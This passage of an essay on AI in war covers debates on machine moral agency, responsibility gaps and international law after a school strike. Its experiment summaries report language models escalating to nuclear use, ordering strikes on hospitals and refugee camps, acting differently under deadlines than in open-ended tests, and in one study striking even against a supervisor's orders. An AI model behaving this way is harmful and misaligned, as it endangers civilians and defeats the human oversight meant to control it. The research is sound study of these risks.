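Some philosophers have questioned whether only humans can be moral agents. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued that a system can be a source of moral good or evil without having a mind, if it interacts with its surroundings, acts without direct prompting and adapts. But they separated this from blame, arguing that people could modify or shut down a harmful system without thinking it guilty. Deborah Johnson replied in 2006 that computers have no intentions of their own, and that their behaviour always leads back to the people who design and use them. In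 *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins doubted that anyone needs such machines, since most of what engineers want from them is ordinary safety.

This debate matters less for decisions about war than it may seem to. Even if Floridi and Sanders are right, the survivors of a strike have nobody to blame unless a person answers for what the machine did. A future system that understood punishment and had something to lose might change that, but making today's software more accurate would not.

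### Language models in simulated crises

Experiments can examine whether AI judges badly. Researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries or asked them what a real country should do. The results are often alarming, but they depend heavily on the design of the test.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, the software replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to simulate accidents.

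In 95% of the games, at least one side crossed Payne's threshold for using tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. That figure may include some games in which the sides made only threats, because his scale ranks the threat of an all-out strike above battlefield use. All-out nuclear war happened three times, and in two of them the accident rule had pushed GPT-5.2 beyond the action it chose. Eight of the 30 options conceded something to the other side, and no model ever picked one, even when it was losing.

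GPT-5.2 behaved differently when it had a deadline. In open-ended games it crossed the tactical threshold only 17% of the time and never won. In games with a time limit it crossed the threshold every time and won 75% of them. Deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. Anyone who had tested the model only in open-ended games would have thought it cautious.

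The game itself encouraged escalation. Players won by taking territory, some prompts told a model that its opportunity might not come again, and the briefing described one leader as unpredictable. Payne also had no human players for comparison, so the games can't show whether people in the same position would have backed down.

In the much larger test by Jensen and colleagues, every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers to scenarios about escalation. Models chose nuclear threats more often, in between 8% and 22% of answers depending on the model. The researchers wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and varied the country and the wording to make 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt to eight models five times, with a short list of possible answers that they shuffled each time.

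The models were also inconsistent. On the escalation prompts, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked once could not know that asking again might have produced the opposite advice. Human experts disagree with each other too, but an official would not rely on a single adviser who kept changing her mind about a nuclear threat.

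The models' answers also depended on which country the prompt named as the one deciding. Averaged across the models, 31% of answers were nuclear for North Korea and 10% for the United States, in otherwise identical situations. Jensen and colleagues avoid calling this bias, since countries do have different nuclear policies. In a smaller set of answers they read closely, a quarter of those written for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. This suggests that the models may partly be predicting what a government would do, whereas an adviser's job is to work out what it should do.

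The test format matters, as the results for Anthropic's models show. Claude Sonnet 4 crossed the tactical threshold in 86% of its games against Payne's other players and itself, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use in the benchmark. The newer version may be more restrained, but a single multiple-choice question is also very different from a long contest with an opponent who keeps escalating. The list of answers can also distort the result. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of arms control questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, each time proposing conditional cooperation. Some of the apparent hostility to arms control in the main test probably came from the lack of that option.

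Drinkall tested whether models follow the laws of war by running 90 simulations of an air conflict among six fictional countries. In each simulation, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 or Llama 3.1 controlled all six countries, and each country chose three actions per turn for 14 turns. Llama ordered at least one strike on a plainly civilian target, such as a hospital or refugee camp, in about two-thirds of its simulations. GPT-4o did so in about a third and Gemini in a sixth. The average expected civilian toll of a strike on a civilian or dual-use target, such as a port or power station, rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

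In each simulation, six countries made three choices in each of 14 turns, for a total of 252. Five of the 30 available actions were strikes on civilian targets, so random choices would have produced about 42 such strikes. Llama averaged about 3.5 and Gemini 0.9. The models avoided civilian targets such as hospitals most of the time, but the law does not allow an army to strike them even occasionally.

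More capable models do better on this kind of test. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed and legal experts' notes on which rules applied. The leading commercial models mostly complied with the law, while small models designed for equipment in the field had violation rates close to 70%. Compressing a model to fit on such equipment made its decisions worse, as did withholding information. Having a model write out its reasoning first reduced violations. The objection that AI judges badly therefore gets weaker as AI improves, but it may still apply to the models soldiers use at the front.

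Few of these experiments include people. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the same briefings and choices as groups of students at American universities, who had played through crises over Greenland, Taiwan, the Middle East and a wildfire. The models made the same choice as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% of the time in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so random guessing would have matched the students' choice roughly 17% to 33% of the time. The models mostly explained their choices in terms of cooperation and stability, which is hard to reconcile with the results of Payne's games, but like the students, they moved to harsher actions in the second round.

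Students are not ministers, and their choices should not be treated as the right answers. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) made a closer comparison, between language models and national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which all five models tested escalated early and most of them occasionally took violent or nuclear action. It also describes tests of 12 later models in which nuclear strikes occurred even against a supervisor's orders.

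These tests don't show how often a deployed system would give bad advice. An army would add its own instructions, documents and software, and officers would ask for several options and could reject them all. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), which uses games of this kind to study conflict, does not claim that its results apply directly to the behaviour of states. Developers have also released stronger models since these tests. The failures are still informative. If a model avoids escalation in one setting and resorts to nuclear weapons in another, its restraint in the first is poor evidence that it is safe to consult in a third. An army would have to test the exact system it plans to use many times, with and without time pressure.

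### The case against human judgment

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, based his case for autonomous weapons on how soldiers actually behave, whereas defenders of human judgment often compare real machines with ideal people. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he argued that machines could eventually follow the laws of war more reliably than soldiers do. A robot does not get frightened, angry or tired. It does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire until its target is confirmed, even if the delay leads to its destruction. It could also report crimes committed by the soldiers beside it.

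Arkin had evidence that soldiers mistreat civilians and misjudge threats. In a 2006 survey by a US Army mental-health team, about 10% of soldiers and marines serving in Iraq said they had mistreated civilians, by damaging property or hitting someone unnecessarily. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect. People under stress also tend to see what they expect. Arkin pointed to the *USS Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. Its crew believed the plane was diving to attack, although the ship's own instruments showed it climbing.

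Arkin's proposed remedy was an "ethical governor", software between the part of a robot that proposes an attack and the weapon that carries it out. The governor would allow an attack only if the robot's orders required it and neither the law nor the rules of engagement forbade it. Arkin claimed only that the governor could do better than people in some narrow situations, not that it would be perfect. He also supported a moratorium on such weapons until someone had shown that it did do better.

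Evidence from outside war supports part of this. The Jerusalem Post reports on economist Ashesh Rambachan's research into how judges decide which defendants to release before trial. The average judge made systematic prediction mistakes on 24% of defendants, and replacing judges with an algorithm appeared to improve results by about 20%. But these were mistakes in prediction, and people had already decided that the algorithm should reduce missed court dates and detention. Rambachan also notes that the comparison depends on whether a judge can see something useful that the algorithm can't. Soldiers often can, for instance that a man walking towards a checkpoint is coming to ask for help.

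An AI's lack of a survival instinct can also be a disadvantage. *The danger of AI in war* (2024), an opinion piece in The Strategist, attributes AI's tendency to escalate to this lack, since the human wish to survive leaves room for diplomacy. The piece has no data of its own, but Payne raises a similar possibility, that fear helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis and that language models have nothing like it. Indifference to being shot could still be useful in a checkpoint robot, because it lets the robot wait, even if a leader's indifference to dying in a nuclear crisis would endanger everyone.

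One critic of Arkin, the computer scientist Noel Sharkey, argued in *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012) that the governor would not work. Even if it contained a rule against attacking civilians, no sensor could reliably identify them, and the law offered no definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into code. This objection was strong when he wrote it and still has force in crowded cities. But it concerns the technology of the day, so Arkin can accept it and wait for the technology to improve.

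Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser (2015) made two deeper objections in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*. The first is that no list of rules can capture moral judgment, because new situations always turn up in which following the list would be wrong. This is a strong objection to Arkin's governor but a weaker one to language models, which learn from huge numbers of examples and feedback on their answers, and can respond sensibly to situations that nobody listed.

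Learning values from people has its own problems. There are few good examples of decisions about war to learn from, and many real decisions were disasters. People disagree, so someone must choose whose judgments a system will copy, and that choice is itself a judgment about values. It is also unclear how reliably a system will act on the values it learns. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's caution came from training in which people rated its answers, and that time pressure overrode this caution. He can't confirm this without access to the training, but it would mean that the model had learned restraint only for situations in which restraint carried little risk.

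The second objection from Purves, Jenkins and Strawser would apply even to a machine that always chose correctly. They hold that a decision to kill should be made for the right reasons, and that a machine has no reasons. They compare the machine to a soldier who obeys every law of war but fights because he hates the people he is killing. Most of us would find something wrong with sending him to fight, even if he never hit a civilian.

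That example is persuasive when everything else is equal. But if the hateful soldier's unit killed half as many civilians as any other, the families living nearby might reasonably want him there. An objection to a machine's motives is weak on its own against a large difference in deaths. That difference does not weaken the objections about authority and answerability in the same way, because people can ask for the safer machine and still insist that someone with the right to decide sends it and answers for what it does.

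Arkin's supporters can meet part of that demand. If a commander with proper authority sets the rules beforehand, a human has made the judgment, and may have made it more calmly than a frightened soldier would. This works best where the goal is clear and the data are good, as in defending a ship against incoming missiles, but it works badly where the right action depends on something the commander did not foresee. For example, a commander might approve attacks on every armed vehicle on a certain road, and an hour later those vehicles might be carrying wounded villagers to hospital.

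## Who can be held responsible for an AI-assisted decision

If the commander's weapon destroys one of the vehicles carrying wounded villagers, it is not obvious who should be held responsible for their deaths. She never ordered an attack on the wounded, the engineers did not design the weapon to attack them, and the weapon itself cannot be held responsible. Some philosophers conclude that nobody is responsible in such cases, and that this is a reason not to use the weapon. Most of their critics think somebody is responsible, but disagree about who and for what.

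### Control and knowledge

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the two usual conditions of responsibility, control and knowledge. If a person meets both, others may ask her to explain her actions, and may rightly resent or praise them.

With ordinary machines, these conditions divide responsibility neatly. The instructions tell the user what the machine will do, which gives her control over it. If she burns her house down with a candle, she is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias argues that machines that learn upset this arrangement:

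1. We can fairly hold people responsible only for what they could control and foresee.
2. A machine that learns while in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither its maker nor its user can predict everything it will do.
3. Neither of them therefore has enough control to be responsible for what it does as a result.
4. Society will not give up such machines, so there will be more and more harms for which nobody is responsible.

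In one of his examples, an office lift that adapts to the traffic in its building leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had altered its own settings since leaving the factory. The delay was not a defect either, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors.

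The second step is less of a problem for armies than for lift companies. An army can stop a model from learning before deployment and test the exact version it will use. But engineers cannot read a neural network's rules directly, so they may still not know how it will respond to a scene unlike those tested. Matthias also concedes that a company might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. This matters because someone who cannot predict a machine's behaviour can still decide whether to use it.

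### Sparrow's surrendering soldiers

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) turned this worry into an argument against autonomous weapons. He imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The AI understood the situation and acted for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, so the bombing was not a malfunction. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks whom we should put on trial when an AI does it.

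The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted that risk. More importantly, a weapon that learns from experience can make choices that its programmers neither intended nor foresaw. Sparrow thinks blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Armies prefer to hold the commander responsible, as they do when artillery shells land in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts this for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But if a weapon really chooses its own targets, the commander's orders influence what it does without determining it. Punishing the commander becomes less fair as the weapon makes more of the choice itself.

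The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that punishment makes sense only for something that can suffer, and whose suffering would matter to us. For a machine to qualify, we would have to feel that we had wronged it if we destroyed it for a crime and then found it innocent. He doubts that any machine will ever meet this standard. One that did would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would no longer spare a life.

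Sparrow's case for a ban also depends on the premise that nobody can fight a war justly unless someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. If nobody can be, he writes, we treat our enemies "like vermin". Their families are entitled to know who killed them and why, and courts cannot punish war crimes if there is nobody to prosecute. He accepts that accidents happen in any war, but he objects to a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible. He compares it to an army of child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but too young to be responsible themselves.

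The argument depends on a weapon having aims of its own. Weapons like the Harpy have none, so by Sparrow's reasoning their users are in the same position as an artillery officer. A drone that mistakes a tractor for a tank is less predictable than a shell, but it has not rejected its orders for reasons of its own. Future weapons run by AI agents that make their own plans could come closer to the aircraft he imagined.

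### Responsibility for taking the risk

Sparrow's critics mostly challenge his claim about the commander. They argue that she controls whether to launch a weapon that might hit the wrong vehicle, even if she does not control which vehicle it hits. Defenders of this argument imagine a killer with two captives and a machine that will kill one at random. He is obviously responsible if he switches it on, although he cannot control which captive dies. The commander has better intentions and may deserve no blame, but she still has to explain why the risk was worth taking, as the head of a mountain rescue team would after sending rangers on a dangerous mission that killed one of them.

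This reply is convincing but limited, because it makes the commander responsible only for taking a risk, and the risk was the same whether or not anyone died. A dead man's family may want someone to be responsible for his death. The reply also holds only if the commander knew roughly how large the risk was. She can't weigh the danger properly if nobody has told her whether the weapon hits the wrong target in one attack out of ten or one out of ten thousand.

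In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) reject the argument that, as with child soldiers, a machine's partial independence excuses the people who deploy it. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted children and made them fight, is clearly responsible for the killings they carried out, even though the children were partly independent. The same reasoning would apply to people who deploy a partly independent machine.

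Simpson and Müller compare weapons to bridges. The authorities set a tolerance level for each bridge, meaning how reliable it must be and under what conditions. If a bridge collapses under a normal load, the builder or the inspector is probably at fault. If a seven-ton truck brings down a bridge marked for five tons, the driver is probably at fault. But if a bridge collapses in a flood that comes once in 300 years, there may be nobody to blame, because the money for a stronger bridge was better spent elsewhere.

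For autonomous weapons, public authorities would be responsible for setting the standard the weapon must meet, engineers for meeting it, and commanders for using the weapon only in approved conditions. If the standard allowed one attack on a civilian for every hundred on combatants, and everyone did their job, nobody would be to blame for a civilian death within that limit. Simpson and Müller accept this only if the weapon puts enemy civilians at less risk than human soldiers would, and if the risk is as low as technology allows. They compare such a weapon to a dam that could burst but still makes the valley below safer from floods.

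These conditions are reasonable but hard to check. Someone would have to collect the results of many attacks, because one wrongful strike does not show that a weapon fails too often, just as one patient's hallucinations do not show that a malaria drug is too dangerous to sell. The comparison with human soldiers also has to cover the whole campaign. If a weapon halves the risk to civilians in each attack but is so cheap that the army attacks three times as often, civilians are in more danger than before.

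### Accepting responsibility in advance

Some philosophers propose that designers and officers accept responsibility in advance for whatever a weapon does, including things they could not have foreseen. Supporters call this a "moral gambit" and insist that people must take it freely and be fully informed. They would also limit it to non-lethal weapons, such as those meant to disable equipment, because an officer who took the gambit with a lethal weapon would be risking other people's lives.

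Consent makes it fairer to hold an officer responsible for something she could not control. But a junior officer may not feel free to refuse when a superior asks for a volunteer, and a government might be glad to have someone else to blame. In another version, a minister or general accepts responsibility as part of the office. Parliament could then question and dismiss that person, which would improve accountability. The victims' families would benefit less, since a minister who resigns over a strike she knew nothing about may be unable to explain why it happened.

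### Many hands and tolerable gaps

Large organisations had similar problems long before AI. Philosophers speak of "many hands" when so many people contribute to a result that it is hard to say who is responsible. Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* argues that the military chain of command solves Sparrow's problem because it already distributes responsibility among the ranks. *Command responsibility in military AI contexts* is more cautious. It finds the theory behind commanders' responsibility sound and its practical use troubling, but not troubling enough to abandon it.

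In a true responsibility gap, everyone behaved properly. The problem of many hands is that several people may be at fault and it is hard to identify them. The two need different remedies, and calling every complicated failure a gap gives institutions an excuse not to investigate. If the preliminary assessment of the Minab strike is right, it looks like a case of many hands, because an inquiry with access to the records could find out who failed to update or check the maps.

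AI could help such an inquiry. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), published by DKI APCSS, a US Defense Department centre in Hawaii, points out that human decisions under stress have always been hard to reconstruct, whereas software can record what information people considered and which options they rejected. But a record of what was on the screen does not show what an officer understood, and armies can keep their records secret.

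In *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (2017), the legal philosopher John Danaher looked at ways for the law to fill responsibility gaps, but in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) he argued that some are welcome. Some choices involve a serious moral loss whatever one decides, and the people who have to make them suffer for it. In his view, leaving some of these choices to machines could spare people that suffering.

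This argument is more persuasive in a hospital than in a war. Patients might agree to let software decide who gets the last bed, since any of them could benefit. In war, the commander would gain the relief while people on the other side bore the harm. Her reluctance to have their deaths on her conscience may help protect them.

### Meaningful human control

A different approach is to design systems and organisations so that gaps are less likely to arise. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out the best-known version in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They propose two conditions:

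- **Tracking**: the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- **Tracing**: at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do, and understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Suppose a targeting system recommends attacking a warehouse because trucks that look like missile launchers are parked outside. Families have started sheltering inside, which is a strong reason not to attack.

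| | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| **Question to ask** | Would the recommendation or the decision change because of the families? | Does someone understand both the system and their own responsibility for using it? |
| **Condition met** | New reports of civilians remove the warehouse from the list, or an officer sees them and rejects it | The commander knows when the system tends to mistake trucks for launchers, and expects to answer for the strike |
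| **Condition not met** | The system has no data on civilians, and the officer has no time to look for any | The engineers know about the mistakes but the commander does not, and each thinks the other is responsible |

On this account, having a person click to approve is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. The targeter who found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" had little control over the result. A ship's automatic missile defence might be under better control if the crew understands it well and switches it on only when no civilian aircraft are nearby. Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, is more cautious. He would prohibit weapons that operate without human supervision, but thinks some weapons might be acceptable under strict conditions if a person supervises them and can intervene.

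The two conditions help identify weaknesses in a system, but they don't establish how much control is enough. Few systems respond to every relevant reason, and people disagree about which reasons are relevant. A targeting system could follow the priorities of a commander who cares too little about civilians. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can reply that the commander's priorities are not the relevant moral reasons, but then someone has to specify those reasons before anyone can test the system.

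### When the operator gets the blame

Sparrow thought that requiring a person to approve every attack would avoid the problem for now, but he expected faster fighting and attacks on communications to push people out of the decision. He also saw that approval would not remove the problem entirely. A fighter pilot, for example, might rely on a display in which AI marks each aircraft as friend or foe. If the display is wrong and the pilot fires, the pilot made the decision but may have had no good way to detect the error.

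Decision support therefore changes the danger, because there is usually somebody to blame but it may be the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an accident with an automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, even if they had little control, protecting the system and the organisation behind it.

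In March 2003, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado near the Kuwaiti border, killing both men on board. The Patriot system had classified the plane as an incoming missile, and the battery's crew fired in what they believed was self-defence. A British inquiry looked well beyond the crew and found problems with the criteria for classifying missiles, the rules of engagement and the equipment that should have identified the plane as friendly. It also found that the crew had been trained mainly to recognise threats rather than false alarms.

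The same approach can be applied to a wrong target recommendation by asking what each person decided and what they could have known:

| Person | Decision | When they would be at fault |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | How the system ranks targets | They failed to measure its errors, or hid them |
| **Buyer** | Whether the system is ready for use | They accepted it without realistic tests |
| **Commander** | How many targets to process, and how fast | They set a pace that made checking impossible |
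| **Operator** | Whether to accept this recommendation | They ignored a reason for doubt and had time to check it |

An operator who had time to check and good reason to doubt the system should still be held responsible, even if others also made mistakes. But if the record shows only who clicked "accept", investigators will find the operator first and may look no further. A useful record would also include who set the pace of decisions, how the system performed in tests and what the operator had been told.

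Even when someone can be blamed, there may be nobody who can give the families the explanation that Sparrow thinks they are owed. If they learn only that the software ranked the building first, they still do not know why anyone thought it right to attack.

### False alarms and ignored warnings

Matthias gives a medical example that also applies to conflict forecasts. A program looks for lung cancer in places that have no specialist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, so it gives more false alarms, which can cause patients great distress and expense. Matthias thinks blaming the programmer for the false alarms would be unfair if everyone knew the program's limits, because a missed cancer is worse.

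In the earlier example of a conflict model, 50 of the 58 warnings were false alarms. If an official acts on a warning and no war follows, that alone does not show that she did anything wrong. She should answer for whether her response made sense given a 14% chance of war. Sending a mediator would be easy to defend. Evacuating aid workers would be harder to defend if it closed the only clinic in the area, and she could not excuse a preventive strike by pointing to the model. The forecasters would share the responsibility if they had presented 14% as near certainty. Whoever decided how readily the model should issue warnings is responsible for that choice.

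Officials who ignored a correct warning are harder to judge fairly, because everyone now knows that war broke out. Since most warnings are false alarms, an official might reasonably have declined to take a drastic step. But with the figures used earlier, mediation was worth trying whenever the chance of war was above 5%. An official who did nothing after a warning that put the chance at 14% made a mistake even if peace held, although she is unlikely to be questioned about it in that case.

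People can be blamed for ignoring a warning only if they also had a duty to act on it and the power to do so. In January 1994, the commander of the UN force in Rwanda, Roméo Dallaire, told UN headquarters that an informant had described preparations to kill Tutsis. Dallaire planned to seize hidden weapons, but headquarters refused permission. The genocide began in April and killed around 800,000 people. An independent inquiry in 1999 found failures in the UN Secretariat, the Security Council and member governments. There was no responsibility gap, because people with the power to act had received a specific warning.

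When anyone can download a monthly forecast, several governments may see the same rising probability, and each may assume that another will respond. Unless institutions assign the duty to respond beforehand, it will be hard to say afterwards who ignored the warning. But if they punish officials only for failing to act before a war, officials will protect themselves by acting on every alarm, however much harm that does. An official who considered a warning and had good reasons not to act on it should be able to say so without being treated as negligent.

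### Legal personality for AI

When it is hard to find a responsible person, the law could make the AI system itself liable. The law already treats companies as legal persons, which can own property, make contracts and pay damages. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider eventually giving the most sophisticated robots a similar status, as "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they caused.

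The most practical argument for making an AI system a legal person is that victims could claim compensation from its own assets or insurance without first proving which engineer or user was at fault. The law already treats companies as legal persons without pretending that they have minds. Other arguments are more ambitious. Some supporters think that a future AI might have interests that deserve legal protection, and The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges the assumption that punishing a machine could never make sense.

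At a Vatican meeting on AI in October 2026, Pope Leo XIV rejected proposals to give AI systems rights or legal personality. According to El Diario de Sonora, he said that doing so risked hiding human responsibility and leaving people who suffer harm to face "a faceless entity". Europa Press reported that he also said decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force must always remain under effective, informed and responsible human control.

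His objection is strongest if legal personality replaces the liability of the people behind the system. A manufacturer could set up a legal person with very little money to hold a dangerous system, and victims could then recover almost nothing. Companies can be misused this way too, but they have directors whom a court can question and sometimes punish. An AI system would have no director unless the law required someone to take that role.

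The objection is weaker if manufacturers and users remain liable alongside the electronic person, because a well-insured electronic person could then give victims another source of money without excusing anyone. But the law can achieve this more simply by requiring manufacturers or users to buy insurance and pay for damage regardless of fault. Legal personality would be even less useful after a wrongful military strike. An insurance payment might help a family rebuild its home, but it would not establish who decided to attack it, and the main legal questions would concern the liability of states and the crimes of individuals.

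## How international law assigns responsibility

Suppose a targeting system marks a school as a barracks, which it was until six years ago. An officer reads the entry and approves a strike, and 40 people die, most of them children. International law can hold the attacking state responsible for these deaths and individuals criminally liable. The two sets of rules differ so much that a state may clearly owe reparation for a strike even if no court could convict anyone for it.

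The strike on the school in Minab was very similar. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) draws on interviews with unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. An analyst had noticed changes to the site by 2019, but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Before the war, Maven cut hours of work on target lists to minutes. Some staff at US Central Command expected it to flag outdated information, though it is unclear why. Staff cuts had reduced the command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site.

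Early reports attributed the Minab school strike to human error rather than AI. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* questions whether the two can be separated so cleanly, because targeting software affects how people process intelligence. The officials' account supports that doubt.

### The state

Under the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), a state is responsible for an act or omission that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts treat most of them as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty.

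Attribution is easy in the school case. The officer belongs to the armed forces, so her conduct counts as the state's, even if she disobeyed orders. So does the conduct of the intelligence agency that left the old entry in the database. The software's role in producing the recommendation doesn't change the attribution, because the state acted through the people who relied on it.

The breach is the attack on a civilian building, and perhaps also the failure to check what the building was. The Articles contain no general requirement of intent or negligence, so nobody has to prove that a particular person was guilty. Investigators can also combine the failures of several people, even if none of them did anything terrible. State responsibility is therefore well suited to the problem of many hands.

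Lawyers disagree about whether a state breaks the law when it attacks a civilian target it reasonably believed was military. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, treats the duty to distinguish civilian from military targets as objective, so an attack on a school is on its face a violation whatever the attackers believed. It notes that the United States accepts a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target was military as a defence. On the American view, a state that checked properly but was still wrong has not breached its duty and owes the families nothing. That defence looks weak for Minab, where commercial satellite images showed the school's painted walls and playground.

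A responsible state must make full reparation, for example by paying compensation. But the claim normally belongs to the victims' government rather than to their families, and the International Court of Justice can hear it only if both states have consented to its jurisdiction. Iran sued the United States there over the airliner that the *USS Vincennes* shot down. The two states settled in 1996, eight years after the attack, with the United States agreeing to pay $61.8 million for the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability.

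The United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, reportedly because it relied on an outdated map. It paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, and the CIA dismissed one officer, but nobody stood trial.

### The officer who approved the strike

Criminal liability depends on what the officer herself knew. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), a crime normally requires both intent and knowledge. The relevant war crime is intentionally directing an attack against a civilian object. The officer meant to hit the building, but she thought it was a barracks. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes liability if it means the person lacked the required intent or knowledge. The mistake does not have to be reasonable, so the Statute usually does not cover carelessness.

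The result changes with her state of mind:

| | She had no reason for doubt | She saw that the entry was six years old and did not check | She knew it was a school |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State responsibility** | Disputed, unless others failed to check | Yes | Yes |
| **War crime by the officer** | No | Disputed | Yes |
| **Military offence, such as neglect of duty** | No | Probably | Yes |
| **Commander's liability for her crime** | None, because there was no crime | Only if her recklessness was a crime | Yes, if the commander should have known and failed to act |

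An officer who sees a warning and goes ahead anyway is reckless because she knowingly takes an unjustified risk. ICC judges have held that recklessness is not enough under Article 30, which requires a person to be aware that the result will follow in the ordinary course of events. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia was less strict. When it convicted General Stanislav Galić in 2003 over the siege of Sarajevo, it accepted that recklessness could suffice for the crime of attacking civilians.

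Lawyers are now having the same argument about Minab. In September 2026, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It concluded that the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) rejects that reasoning, though its author regards the whole American attack on Iran as a crime of aggression. Just Security had also considered a war crimes conviction unlikely, based on the facts known at the time.

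Marta Bo, interviewed in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), takes a view closer to the UN mission's. She accepts that a failure to take precautions is not a war crime in itself, but says a gross failure can be evidence of intent or recklessness. She thinks the failure at Minab was so obvious that the targeting staff would struggle to deny that they accepted the risk. Kumar (2026) likewise argues in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* that a reckless attack may be criminal.

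Even if recklessness is enough, the mission's finding would be hard to turn into a conviction, because it attributes awareness of the risk to "the US", and a criminal court has to find a person who had the required state of mind. The analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 did not order the strike, and the officers who ordered it may never have seen the analyst's remarks. The state can still be responsible for what its officials collectively knew and did.

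The ICC would also need jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor Iran has joined it. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction for crimes on its territory. But the same UN mission accused Iranian authorities of committing crimes against humanity during protests that began in late 2025, so Iran's leaders have reason to keep ICC prosecutors away.

Prosecution is more realistic under national military law. Just Security points to Article 92 of the US military code, which makes neglect of duty an offence. Prosecutors would have to show that a service member had a duty to check or update the target data, knew or should have known of it, and negligently failed to carry it out. They would not have to prove intent to hit a school. But Article 92 applies only to people in uniform, so it would not cover a civilian analyst or an engineer at a software company.

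### The commander

Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes military commanders liable for crimes by forces under their effective control. It applies if they knew, or should have known, that their forces were committing or about to commit crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish those crimes. Just Security describes a stricter test, under which a superior must have known or consciously disregarded clear information, but the Statute applies that test to civilian superiors, not military commanders.

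Article 28 therefore applies to some careless commanders, but only if a subordinate committed a crime. If the officer in the school case made an honest mistake, she committed no war crime, and her commander cannot be liable for failing to prevent one. For a commander, knowing that the target database was full of old entries is different from knowing about crimes.

Software cannot take the place of the subordinate in command responsibility, because a targeting system has no intent and so cannot commit the underlying crime. Commanders are also supposed to prevent crimes by training, supervising and punishing people, and a program cannot be punished. However, a commander can switch the system off, and one who keeps using it despite knowing that it often mistakes schools for barracks could be directly liable for the attacks that follow.

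The American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof reached a similar conclusion about autonomous weapons in her 2016 article *War Torts*. If the law treats such a system as a weapon, the person who deploys it is criminally liable only if they intended civilian harm or foresaw that it was reasonably likely. This means that no one is directly liable unless someone acted wilfully.

### Duties before the strike

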